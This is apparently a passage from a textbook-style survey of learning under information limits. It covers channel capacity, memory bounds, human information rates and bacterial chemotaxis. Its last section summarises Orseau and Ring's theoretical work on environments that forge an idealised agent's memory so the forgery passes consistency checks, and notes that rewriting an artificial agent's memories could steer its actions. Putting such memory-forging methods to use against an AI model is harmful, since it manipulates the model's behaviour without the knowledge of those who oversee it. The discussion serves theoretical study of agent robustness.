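Case and Moelius also gave the count to an iterative learner. It can then learn the class of program sets, because its guess can hold p and the count gives it the running time. It still cannot learn the positive integers together with the finite sets containing 0. The texts 1, 2, 3, 7, 0, 0, ... and 1, 2, 3, 8, 0, 0, ... have the same count at every step, so the learner cannot tell them apart if neither the 7 nor the 8 changes its guess. A clock can replace memory in coin testing, but here the count does not record which numbers have appeared. Case and Moelius proved that iterative learners with a count and set-driven learners can each learn classes that the other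 cannot.

### No limit on the size of a guess

None of these results limits the size of a guess. An iterative learner can learn the class of all finite sets by adding each new example to its guess. If the language has a million members, the guess is eventually a list of a million numbers, and the learner has forgotten only the order of the examples and how often each one appeared. The results don't limit the size of a stored example either. The learner that stores the largest number so far needs more and more bits if the language is the positive integers, as does any learner that counts its own steps.

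A machine with m states can make at most m different guesses, so it can learn at most m languages. But for any finite list of languages, some finite machine without a clock can learn them all. For every pair of languages where the first is not contained in the second, the designer picks a number that is in the first but not the second. The machine records which of these numbers have appeared. It guesses a listed language that contains all the recorded numbers and has no other such language inside it. Once all the picked numbers in the true language have appeared, every listed language that contains them also contains the true language, so the machine guesses correctly from then on.

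For N languages, this takes at most N × (N − 1) bits. One bit, recording whether 2 has appeared, is enough to tell the multiples of 4 from the multiples of 2. Unlike a finite machine without a clock in the two-coin problem, this machine eventually stops making mistakes, because a single example can permanently rule out a language.

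## Learning through a narrow and noisy channel

The machine that distinguishes multiples of 4 from multiples of 2 needs only one bit of memory, but every example must be correct. If noise turns a single 4 into a 2, the machine guesses wrong forever. Physical learners get their input through channels that introduce errors and carry a limited amount of information per second, and neither a larger memory nor a faster computer removes that limit.

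### What a noisy answer is worth

Suppose a learner asks yes/no questions, and noise flips each answer with a probability of 11%. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that every channel has a capacity, an upper limit on the rate at which it can carry information reliably. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives his formula, which for one use of a channel is

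C = max [H(Y) − H(Y | X)]

Here X is the true answer, Y is the answer that arrives, and the maximum is over how often each true answer occurs. H(Y) is largest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty due to noise, and it equals 0.5 bits when each answer has an 11% chance of being flipped. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per use.

Yes-or-no answers that are right 89% of the time carry only half as much information as answers that are always right, because the learner doesn't know which ones are wrong. A list of the wrong ones would take about half a bit per answer.

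The capacity is 0.92 bits per answer when 1% of answers are flipped, 0.03 bits when 40% are flipped, and zero at 50%. A channel that flips every answer carries a full bit per answer again, because a learner that knows this can flip them all back. If the learner considers a flip rate of 89% as likely as one of 11%, the first answer gives it no information, and it would have to start with some questions whose answers it already knows.

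### One hypothesis in a million

Twenty error-free answers can single out one of 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the number of noisy answers this takes. If a learner has to name one of N hypotheses and is wrong with probability e, then

H(hypothesis | answers) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The right-hand side is the most information that anyone would need to correct the learner's guess. It takes at most h(e) bits to tell the learner whether the guess is right, and if it is wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) bits to say which of the others is true.

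If all the hypotheses are equally likely, the learner starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, and n noisy answers remove at most n/2 of them. The inequality then limits how well it can do:

| Answers received | Lowest possible chance of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 38 | 4% |

The limit disappears at 40 answers, so a reliable choice takes roughly 40 uses of the channel at best. Simple methods need many more. For example, a learner could ask for each of the 20 binary digits of the hypothesis's number five times and take the majority answer. That takes 100 uses and still picks the wrong hypothesis 20% of the time. Shannon proved that better codes can send arbitrarily close to half a bit per use with almost no errors, but only for messages much longer than 20 bits.

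In ordinary communication, the sender chooses a code that suits the channel. A learner observing the world has no such sender, so it can get the advantage of a good code only by choosing its questions well.

### No later computation restores what was lost

The data processing inequality makes this loss permanent. Let W be the fact that the learner wants to know, Y its observations and S its state. If W can affect S only through Y, then

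I(W; S) ≤ I(W; Y)

Anyone who has Y can carry out the learner's computation and produce S, so S contains no information about W that Y lacks. This holds even if the learner has an internal random number generator, because its numbers carry no information about W.

Asking the same question five times improves the answer by using the channel four more times, so it is not an exception. Neither is software that sharpens a blurred photograph, because the details it adds come from what its designers or training data supplied about how photographs usually look. Those details may be wrong.

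Every further noisy step reduces the information. If the learner's own memory also flips 11% of the answers as it stores them, about 20% of the stored answers are wrong, and each one carries 0.29 bits instead of 0.5.

### A clean channel can still teach slowly

Capacity limits how much a channel can carry, but what arrives may have little to do with the question. Suppose a learner sees every toss of a coin without error and wants to know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 51% of the time. Each toss is worth almost a full bit as a record of what the coin did. As evidence about the bias, it is worth very little. Heads multiplies the odds on the 51% coin by 1.02, and tails multiplies them by 0.98. In bits, heads adds 0.0286 to the logarithm of the odds and tails subtracts 0.0291. With the 51% coin, the average gain is

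0.51 × 0.0286 − 0.49 × 0.0291 ≈ 0.0003 bits per toss

A learner with a perfect count needs about 54,000 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one and be wrong only 1% of the time. If it receives the results through a channel that flips 11% of them, the 51% coin appears to land heads 50.78% of the time, and the learner needs about 89,000 tosses. Halving the channel's capacity therefore has a much smaller effect on the number of tosses needed than the weakness of the evidence does.

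### Choosing questions and taking what comes

Suppose a machine part works below some temperature and fails above it, and the temperature scale has about a million steps. A learner that chooses which temperatures to test can halve the remaining range each time and find the exact threshold in 20 tests. If the temperatures come at random, the learner must see the steps on both sides of the threshold to be certain, which takes about 1.6 million tests on average. After 1,000 random tests, it has narrowed the threshold to a range of about 2,000 steps, and most further tests fall outside that range and add no information.

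Random questions can be almost as efficient as chosen ones. In the parity problem, each random string splits the remaining candidates in half, whichever ones remain. 27 error-free answers are enough to reduce a million candidates to one 99% of the time, so a learner that could choose its questions would save only a few. A learner with a single coin to toss has nothing to choose, because every toss is equally informative.

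Fano's limit still applies when the learner chooses its own questions. A noisy answer carries at most half a bit, whatever the question, and the learner gets the full half bit only if yes and no seem equally likely beforehand. Choosing such a question takes memory, because the right question depends on what the learner has already learned.

### Keeping only a few bits of each observation

Some learners receive a lot at once but can keep only a little of it. For example, a learner might see 1,000 coins tossed together in each round, where one coin lands heads 60% of the time and the rest are fair. If it counts the heads for every coin, it can find the biased one with 99% confidence in about 800 rounds. A learner that can keep only one bit from each round could watch one coin at a time and move on once that coin seems fair, but this takes on the order of 100,000 rounds.

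Shamir (2013), in *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation*, proved that no cleverer choice of bits avoids this kind of loss. Let d be the number of coins, ρ the extra chance of heads (0.1 here), m the number of rounds and b the number of bits kept from each. For any method, there is at least one coin such that, if it is the biased one, the chance of naming it is at most

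3/d + 21 × √(m × ρ² × b / d)

The number of rounds must therefore grow in proportion to d/(b × ρ²), whereas a learner that keeps everything needs on the order of log(d)/ρ². The bound holds even if the learner can look at the whole round and use all the bits it kept earlier when deciding what to keep. With b = 0, the bound reduces to 3/d, which is about as good as picking a coin at random.

The constant 21 makes the bound useless for 1,000 coins, where it requires only 56 rounds for an even chance of success. For a billion coins it requires about 57 million rounds, while a learner that keeps everything needs fewer than 4,500.

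Leaving out constants, one toss of the biased coin carries about ρ² = 0.01 bits about which coin is biased. A one-bit summary of 1,000 coins, made without knowing which coin matters, holds on average at most 0.001 bits about any particular coin. The data processing inequality limits what the summary reveals to the smaller of these, 0.001 bits. Shamir proved a much tighter limit, of the order of their product, 0.00001 bits. The limit is this low because the summary probably concerns the wrong coin, and even when it concerns the right one, a single toss reveals little.

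Earlier in 2013, Yuchen Zhang, John Duchi and colleagues studied machines that each hold part of the data and send short messages to a centre. As Shamir notes, their messages were much too short to contain the answer, so some loss was to be expected. But for large d, a learner can lose a great deal even when it keeps more bits per round than the answer contains. Naming one coin in 1,000, for example, takes only ten bits. Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager made the conjecture about parity that Raz later proved. They also showed that parity is hard for learners that extract only a few bits from each example.

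The coin result extends to a learner that repeatedly chooses among d actions and, after each choice, receives only b bits about the losses of all the actions. Over T rounds, its excess loss compared with the best single action grows at least as fast as √(d × T / b). If the learner sees every action's loss, the excess can be as low as √(T × log d), ignoring constants. Letting the learner choose which bits to receive does not close the gap, because at the start it does not know which bits would be useful.

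### Memory in place of bandwidth

Information also has to travel inside an agent, from its sensors to whatever selects its actions, and this takes a lot of energy. *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013) cites estimates that the eyes of a resting fly use 10% of its energy and that the human brain uses about 20% of a person's. Van Dijk asks how little information the internal channels can carry without making the agent perform worse.

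Memory can reduce how much information those channels have to carry. Suppose a signal is 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps its value from one step to the next 90% of the time. An agent without memory needs 1 bit per step from its sensor to respond to the current value. If the agent and the sensor both remember the last value, the sensor only has to report changes, which takes an average of 0.47 bits per step with efficient coding. However, an agent that misses one report will respond wrongly until something corrects it.

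Another way to save bandwidth is to divide decisions into layers, so that one part of the agent settles the general direction and another the details. van Dijk found that layers and memory each reduce the bandwidth needed in one place or at one moment but increase it elsewhere or for the agent as a whole. Combining them let every part work with less bandwidth, without raising the total or reducing performance. His agents had a known task, however, so the result is about the bandwidth needed to act well. An agent that is still learning cannot yet tell which information it can safely leave out.

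### Ten bits per second

People take in an enormous amount of sensory information and seem to use very little of it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions or answers a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes per second, but English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit.

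| Task | What the person produces or takes in | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | One of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The last three are feats of champions, and they are the most relevant to learning because they measure how fast a person can take in and retain information. Slow fingers cannot explain the low rates. The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude, since the same survey lists 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

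Zheng and Meister base their estimate of the inflow on the cones, the eye's colour receptors. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has 6 million of them, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second, or 100 million times the rate of behaviour. But the ratio depends on where one measures the inflow. The optic nerve, which carries the signal out of the eye, has a capacity of 100 million bits per second or less. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts the inflow from all the senses at about 10 million bits per second, which is still a million times the 10 bits per second of behaviour.

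The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and a colleague, Pruszynski, published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the reply as an example of resistance to the estimate.

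Much of this disagreement is about which differences count as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that striking a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate, because it doesn't change the text. Striking a piano key slightly harder would change the music. The 10 bits per second is therefore a rate for particular tasks, not a measure of everything the nervous system does.

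Learning depends on how much of the input leaves a lasting trace. At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, could hold up to 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. If both figures are roughly right, a lifetime of input is far too little to fill the brain's storage.

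Unconscious learning could overturn this conclusion. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. They argue that narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to about 2 bits, and that the brain does not need to learn it separately for each part of the visual field. Their figure does not include the information needed to specify which range the kitten saw, but giving the range's centre and width to the nearest degree would take only about 15 bits, so their argument still holds. It is less convincing for skills such as walking, because nobody has counted how many bits a child acquires.

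### No input at all

An agent whose input channel has zero capacity can't learn from experience, so its beliefs are only as accurate as its prior. If it starts with a million equally likely hypotheses, its chance of naming the right one stays at one in a million. If its prior is 90% on the heads coin, it will name that coin every time. It will then be right 90% of the time if 90% of the coins are heads coins, and always wrong if they are all tails coins.

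A prior can fit the world by luck, or because it already contains information about the world, supplied for example by a designer or by evolution. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human genome could contribute at most about 0.8 gigabytes to the brain. An agent without input can still compute what its prior implies.

The agent's knowledge also goes out of date when the world changes unpredictably. Suppose the agent observes the signal that keeps its value 90% of the time, but sees it only once. Its best guess is right 90% of the time after one step, 66% after five and 55% after ten, when the observation provides less than 0.01 bits of information about the current value. But if the world repeats 1 1 0 forever, an agent that sees the 0 once can predict every later symbol, as long as its steps stay synchronized with the world's.

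## A bacterium that climbs a chemical gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food using about a hundredth of a bit of information per second, whereas people act on roughly ten bits per second. The bacterium tends to move towards higher concentrations of attractants, such as the amino acids serine and aspartate, and away from harmful substances. This behaviour is called chemotaxis. The cell has no nervous system, so its whole agent state consists of molecules.

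### Running and tumbling

The cell is about 2 micrometres (µm) long and has five to eight flagella, which are helical filaments turned by rotary motors. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation* (Segall, 1985) describes how it swims. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a run of about one second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. The next run goes in a random direction.

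When the concentration of attractant is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs that happen to lead up the gradient last longer. A cell that could move only up or down the gradient, with upward runs of 1.1 seconds and downward runs of 1 second, would drift upwards at about 5% of its swimming speed without choosing a direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* points out that "chemokinesis" would be a more accurate name, because the chemical changes how often the cell turns, not which way.

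### Comparing the present with the past

A cell could in principle detect a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, but Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that the difference would be hard to detect. Bacteria respond strongly to a gradient in which the concentration changes by a factor of about 2.7 over 20 millimetres. In that gradient, the concentrations at the two ends of the cell differ by only one part in 10,000. At a concentration of one micromolar, a small volume of liquid next to either end contains about 60 molecules of attractant, and chance alone changes that number by about 8.

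Swimming adds another problem, because a moving cell meets more molecules at its front than at its back even without a gradient, as Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed in *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977). This false difference is about 600 times the real one, according to their formulas, for a cell swimming at 15 µm per second in a gradient with a length of 14 millimetres.

Comparing concentrations over time avoids both problems, because the cell travels about ten times its own length in one second. Macnab and Koshland tested whether bacteria do this using *Salmonella typhimurium*, a species that swims in much the same way. They moved the cells from one uniform concentration of serine to another within 0.2 seconds and then watched them. The serine was now equally concentrated everywhere, so a cell that compared its two ends would have detected no difference.

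After a rise from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and the effects of some increases lasted five minutes. After a fall from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, the cells tumbled constantly and took 12 seconds to recover. Cells that went through the same mixing without a change in concentration swam normally. In a blind test, two observers each identified the kind of change correctly in all 15 cases. The cells' behaviour depended on a concentration that was no longer there, so they must have kept some trace of it.

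*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (Segall, Block and Berg, 1986) measured how far back this trace goes in *E. coli*. In such experiments, an antibody fixes one flagellum to a glass slide, so the motor turns the cell's body instead. The direction of rotation shows whether a free cell would be running or tumbling. After a brief pulse of attractant, the motor turns more than usual in the running direction, then less than usual, and returns to normal within about five seconds. The cell weights the past second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and responds to the difference.

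If the weights were even within each period, the cell would compare the average concentration half a second ago with the average two and a half seconds ago. On a straight run at 20 µm per second, the cell covers 40 µm between those two moments. In a gradient with a length of 10 millimetres, the concentration changes by 0.4% over that distance.

### Memory in the receptors

Macnab and Koshland had predicted that the comparison would need a fast process that reflects the present and a slow one, acting against it, that reflects the past. The slow process turned out to be methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to the receptors that bind attractant. The receptors control an enzyme, CheA, whose activity makes tumbles more likely. When the concentration rises, the following happens:

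1. More attractant binds to the receptors. CheA's activity drops within a fraction of a second, and the cell tumbles less.
2. A second enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups mainly to inactive receptors, while a third, CheB, removes them mainly from active ones. The receptors therefore gain methyl groups.
3. Each added group makes a receptor more active. Over several seconds, CheA returns to its old level, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate although the concentration is still high.

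When the concentration falls, the same steps run in reverse. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the recent concentration, and CheA's activity depends on how the current concentration differs from it. The running estimate in the toilet-paper program served the same purpose.

Mutants that lack both CheR and CheB weight the past second much as normal cells do, but they don't give negative weight to the seconds before it. After a small step in concentration, Segall, Block and Berg saw no adaptation for up to 12 seconds. With longer steps, the mutants partially adapted over more than 30 seconds, so methylation may not be the only slow process in the cell.

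### The limit on sensing and the length of the memory

Attractant molecules reach the cell at random, so even a perfect detector would misjudge the concentration. If N molecules arrive, the typical error is a fraction 1/√N. Berg and Purcell found that the smallest possible error is about

1 / √(T × c × a × D)

where T is the measuring time, c the concentration, a the cell's radius and D the rate at which the molecules diffuse. For a cell with a radius of 1 µm, a typical small molecule and a concentration of one micromolar, the error after one second is about 0.13%. On a one-second run up the 10-millimetre gradient, the concentration rises by 0.2%, which is hardly more than the error.

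More receptors would help very little. A molecule that has bumped into the cell will probably bump into it many more times before it drifts away, so scattered receptors can catch many of the molecules that a fully covered surface would. About 3,100 receptors, covering less than a thousandth of the surface, are enough to catch half. A molecule that comes back after being caught gives no new information about the concentration.

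The formula also shows why a shorter memory would be less useful to the cell. If the cell measures for half as long, the change in concentration is half as large and the error is 1.4 times as large, so the ratio of signal to noise falls to about a third. But too long a memory holds measurements from before the last tumble, when the cell was swimming in another direction. Even without a tumble, collisions with water molecules turn the cell off course within a few seconds. Berg and Purcell concluded from several experiments that cells make their comparison in about one second, and that even five seconds would be too long.

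The best memory also depends on whether the cell needs to climb the gradient quickly or stay at the top. According to *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, the response that makes cells gather most tightly at a peak in concentration would at first carry them down the gradient. A response calculated to do reasonably well at both tasks closely matches the one that Segall, Block and Berg measured.

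### A hundredth of a bit per second

To find out whether information limits how fast cells climb, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) first calculated the highest speed that a given information rate allows (*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*). This speed grows with the square root of the rate, so four times the information allows twice the speed. The rate counts only the influence of the concentration on the cell. The cell's swimming also changes the concentration it encounters, so even a cell that ignores attractant produces a correlation between its movements and those changes.

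They then measured the rate at which CheA's activity picks up information about whether the concentration is rising or falling. This took three sets of measurements:

- **The signal.** They tracked swimming cells to find how their velocity varies. In a known gradient, the velocity determines how quickly the concentration around the cell changes.
- **The response.** They held hundreds of cells in place and raised or lowered the attractant by 10%, ten times each. A fluorescent signal from two proteins further down the pathway showed how CheA's activity changed.
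- **The noise.** They recorded how CheA's activity fluctuates when the concentration stays constant.

Together these gave a rate of 0.22 bits per second, multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness per millimetre. The researchers also tracked cells in real gradients to see how fast they climbed:

| Length of the gradient | Information rate | Time to gain one bit | Climbing speed | Highest speed for that rate |
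|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.002 bits per second | 8 minutes | 0.4 µm per second | 0.65 µm per second |
| 5 mm | 0.009 bits per second | 2 minutes | 0.9 µm per second | 1.3 µm per second |
| 2.5 mm | 0.035 bits per second | 28 seconds | 1.7 µm per second | 2.6 µm per second |

The cells reached about 66% of the highest speed that their information allowed. A cell would need one bit per run to know for certain whether the concentration was rising. A hundredth of a bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that is right 56% of the time. The cell can still make progress with such poor answers because it gets a new one about every second, and the small advantage adds up over many runs.

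### Arriving molecules or internal noise

Berg and Purcell concluded that the cell's design was close to the best that physics allows, and most researchers accepted this for decades. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025; *Nature Physics*, January 2026), the same group compared the information in CheA's activity with what an ideal detector could extract from the arriving molecules. In very shallow gradients, the cells captured at most about 1.4% of the ideal detector's information. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, but only because an ideal detector has little left to gain there. Slow fluctuations in CheA's own activity were much larger than the noise from arriving molecules, so the main limit is inside the cell.

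A typical cell therefore makes good use of the information that reaches CheA, but CheA receives only a small part of what is available outside the cell. By the square-root rule, a cell with a hundred times the information could climb about ten times as fast.

Mattingly and colleagues traced the older conclusion to Berg and Purcell's assumption that a cell must work out on each run whether it is going up or down the gradient. In simulations by Mattingly's group, cells climbed a gradient even though the signal-to-noise ratio was about 35 times too low to work this out. Cells also pack their receptors densely together, whereas Berg and Purcell had inferred that the receptors must be spread widely over the surface, which is the best arrangement for counting molecules.

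Estimates of how close other bacteria come to the physical limit depend on the calculation. An earlier study put the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* within a factor of about six of the limit, assuming that the cell starts a new measurement every 0.1 seconds. But the signal stays similar for about 0.45 seconds, and the available information grows with the cube of the measuring time. Mattingly and colleagues therefore argue that the true gap is about 90 times larger.

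Nobody yet knows why *E. coli* loses so much information. Its receptors have to work over a wide range of concentrations, and a more accurate system might use too much energy. The cells may also rarely need that accuracy, because a migrating population can create gradients much steeper than those in the experiments. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) finds the result compelling but notes that it rests mainly on information theory, and he calls for detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry to test it further.

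Endres also questions whether the loss matters. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and he calculates in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) that these errors cancel on average in shallow gradients. Noise does more harm to the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Its larger cells pick a direction by comparing concentrations across their bodies, so an error sends them the wrong way. The two positions are compatible because Endres finds that noise barely slows a cell whose response strength is fixed. A cell with less noise could respond more strongly to the same signal and climb faster.

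### Tracking and learning

Whether this counts as inductive inference is open to dispute. It arguably does, because the cell estimates a hidden quantity, the current trend in concentration, from a noisy stream of molecules. When the concentration has risen, the cell swims on, which helps it climb only if the concentration keeps rising. On this view, the cell acts on an expectation about something unobserved, based on what it has observed. Mattingly and colleagues show that the information useful for climbing is the same as the information that past observations give about the signal in the next instant.

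The cell may not estimate anything. Mattingly and colleagues warn that CheA's activity is not necessarily the cell's estimate of the trend, and Endres describes a strategy in which the cell never works out the gradient's direction. But if that disqualified the cell, it would also disqualify the coin-testing machines, whose states contain no explicit probabilities. Those states still change with the evidence and affect the machines' guesses, just as the cell's methyl groups change with the evidence and affect its tumbling.

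A more serious objection is that the cell never revises its model of the world. It resembles an observer who already knows how the even process works and only has to track whether the process is in its even or odd state. The cell does not learn from experience that aspartate is worth pursuing, or that a ten-second-old measurement is nearly useless. Segall notes that cells also respond to attractant-like substances they cannot digest. Their response therefore depends on what binds to their receptors, not on whether they find food.

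On this view, the learning happened through evolution. Cells whose memory was poorly suited to their environment left fewer descendants, so the surviving update rule reflects the gradients that earlier generations met. Selection can build in quite specific expectations. *Learning in a simple biological system* cites work in which populations of *E. coli* anticipated regular changes in their environment.

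Tracking and learning differ in how long the facts involved stay true, not in whether the update rule is fixed. Every agent in the minimal model has a fixed rule, including the machine that tells two coins apart, and that machine learns a lasting fact. A tumble, by contrast, makes the old trend irrelevant, so the cell has to forget it, and a cell that has climbed a hundred gradients starts the next one with no advantage.

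The cell comes closer to learning when it adapts to the background concentration, which changes more slowly. After it has adapted to a high background, the same absolute increase in concentration affects it less, so past experience has changed how it responds to new evidence. But evolution fixed in advance which quantity the cell can adjust to, so *E. coli* makes inductive inferences about its present surroundings without learning what kind of world it lives in.

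### Learning in other single cells

Some single cells retain more specific lessons. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single large cell, at first hesitates to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food, but after five days of crossings it hardly reacts. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that moulds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and that moulds used to caffeine still avoided quinine, which rules out fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity. This change is habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism stops responding to a repeated stimulus. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that the single-celled *Stentor* similarly learns to ignore harmless mechanical disturbances. The mechanisms in both organisms remain unclear.

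Evidence that single cells can learn to associate two stimuli is weaker. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire baited with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*. More and more of the cells clung to the wire, even when she finally lowered it without bait. Critics objected that the bait had left bacteria in the water, which would have attracted the cells anyway. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* describes a replication in which the effect disappeared if the experimenters stirred the water before the final test. Stirring would have dispersed any leftover bacteria, but it might also have disturbed the cells enough to erase what they had learned. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue that the criticisms of Gelber's work should be re-examined.

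## An agent whose memory the environment can rewrite

If stirring the water did make *Paramecium* forget, the outside world erased something the cells had learned and taught them nothing new. The minimal model of a learner can't represent this, because the world can affect the agent's state only through an observation, and the agent's own update rule determines the effect. Physical memories lack this protection. A car accident can erase part of a person's memory, and suggestion can add events that never happened. Orseau and Ring (2012) give both examples in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* and ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could notice such a change.

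Their agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule, called its policy, and carries only its memory from step to step. The environment supplies that memory. At every step, it receives the agent's action and returns a whole history, a list of actions and observations that the agent takes to be its past. An environment that leaves the memory intact returns the old list with one new entry, but others may return anything. The environment cannot change the policy, but the companion paper, *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removes this restriction.

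### True and counterfeit histories

Orseau and Ring call a history true if two conditions have held at every step so far:

- The memory had exactly one entry for each step that had passed.
- The environment only added entries at the end and never changed an old one.

Any other history is counterfeit. The definition depends on how the memory came about, so if the environment changes an entry and later restores it, the history is counterfeit even though its contents match the true one. The agent cannot tell the two apart because it has access only to the contents.

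The paper's first theorem proves that the agent can still detect some forgeries. An agent with a deterministic policy can work out what it would have done at each step in its record, given the entries before it. If any recorded action differs, the history has been forged.

Suppose the agent's policy is to output 1 if it has observed an odd number of 1s so far, and 0 otherwise. It acts before each observation, so if it observes 1, 1, 0, its actions are 0, 1, 0. If the environment then changes the first observation to a 0, the agent can tell that something is wrong, because it would have followed that 0 with a 0 and the record has a 1. But if the environment also changes the actions to 0, 0, 1, the record is consistent again. An agent whose policy is to always do the same thing can never detect a changed observation, because no observation would have made it act differently.

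The second theorem shows that the environment can forge the agent's memory any number of times and still pass this check. For example, it can leave the memory alone for ten steps, delete the last five entries, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers roughly 500, and the environment has tampered with its memory about 100 times. Every recorded action is still the one the policy would have chosen, because an observation can influence only later actions, and the environment has deleted those.

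The environment also gains information about the agent that the agent cannot have. It has a record of how the agent reacted to the original observation and, after the deletion, to the replacement, while the agent has a record of only one of these trials.

### A watch that the environment cannot reach

An agent with a reliable clock can detect this trick, since a record of 500 entries cannot be complete at step 1,000. Orseau and Ring therefore consider such an agent. To deceive an agent that checks both the time and its recorded actions, the environment has to supply a record of the right length that includes the actions the agent would have taken in the invented past.

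There may be no environment that can do this, because the environments in the model are computer programs, while the agents are ideal reasoners in the style of AIXI, which no program can imitate in general. Orseau and Ring make a claim about each of three such agents. They argue for these claims but don't prove them, and they call them "statements" rather than theorems.

One agent tries only to predict its observations correctly. The argument that an environment can forge its memory forever runs as follows:

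1. Take a world that always shows 0 and a world that always shows 1. In either world, the agent makes only finitely many wrong predictions. After some step T, its behaviour in both is regular enough for a program to compute.
2. The environment shows 0s for T steps. It then replaces the entire record with the one that the agent would have in the world of 1s. At the next step it switches back to the record of 0s, and it keeps alternating.
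3. The actions in both records are correct. The environment can store the first T actions of each in a finite table and compute the rest.

The agent's next action depends only on its current record, so at one step it acts as if it had only ever seen 0s, and at the next as if it had only ever seen 1s.

A reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as possible, is open to the same trick. AIXI is an agent of this kind. In some environments it stops exploring after a while and settles into behaviour that a program can compute, and the rest of the argument carries over. Orseau and Ring consider two defences:

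- **Exploring forever.** The agent would still have to collect reward in a growing share of its steps. If the environment can predict which steps those are, it can still forge the record.
- **Encrypting the record.** This requires an environment that lets the agent write to its own memory, and the environment that shows only 0s does not.

They add that rewriting an artificial agent's memories might be a particularly effective way to change what it does, even if its goal stays the same.

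The third agent seeks knowledge by picking the actions that rule out possible environments fastest. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can forge this agent's memory infinitely often. If a program could always predict the agent's next action, there would be a possible environment that matches the true one as long as the agent acts as predicted, and differs as soon as it does anything else. The agent would never discover which of the two it was in. But Orseau showed in 2011 that a knowledge-seeking agent eventually tells such environments apart, so no program can keep predicting its actions.

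Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in the remaining step, from unpredictable actions to unforgeable memories. Without predicting anything, an environment might systematically change the true record into another consistent one. Swapping all the 0s and 1s would fail, because the agent's first action is always the same, but Orseau and Ring do not rule out cleverer changes. The number of forgeries can also be large even if it is finite, and one may be enough to do harm.

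The defence also fails for any deterministic agent that a computer can run. An environment with more computing power can invent any sequence of observations and run a copy of the agent's program to find the matching actions. The resulting record has the right length and passes the check at every entry. The ideal knowledge seeker avoids this problem only because no program computes its choices. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far from computable such agents are.

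### When it pays to act at random

An agent could make itself unpredictable by flipping coins. The environment would have about a one in a million chance of guessing 20 flips correctly. But the agent's only record of its flips is the memory the environment supplies, and almost any sequence of actions it finds there is one it might have chosen. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history.

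They do prove, in the paper's third theorem, that random choices can be worth a great deal when the environment controls the memory. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and its memory is always in one of two states, "blank" or "won", after the first step. The environment works like this:

1. After steps 1 and 2, it sets the memory to "blank" and gives no reward. It keeps its own note of what the agent did at step 2.
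2. From step 3 on, it compares each action with that note. If they match, the memory becomes "blank" and the reward is 0. If they differ, the memory becomes "won" and the reward is 1.

A deterministic agent finds a blank memory at step 2 and goes, say, left. At step 3 its memory is blank again, so it goes left again. It goes left forever and always earns 0. It cannot decide to try the other direction, because it cannot remember having gone left. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step goes the other way half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2.

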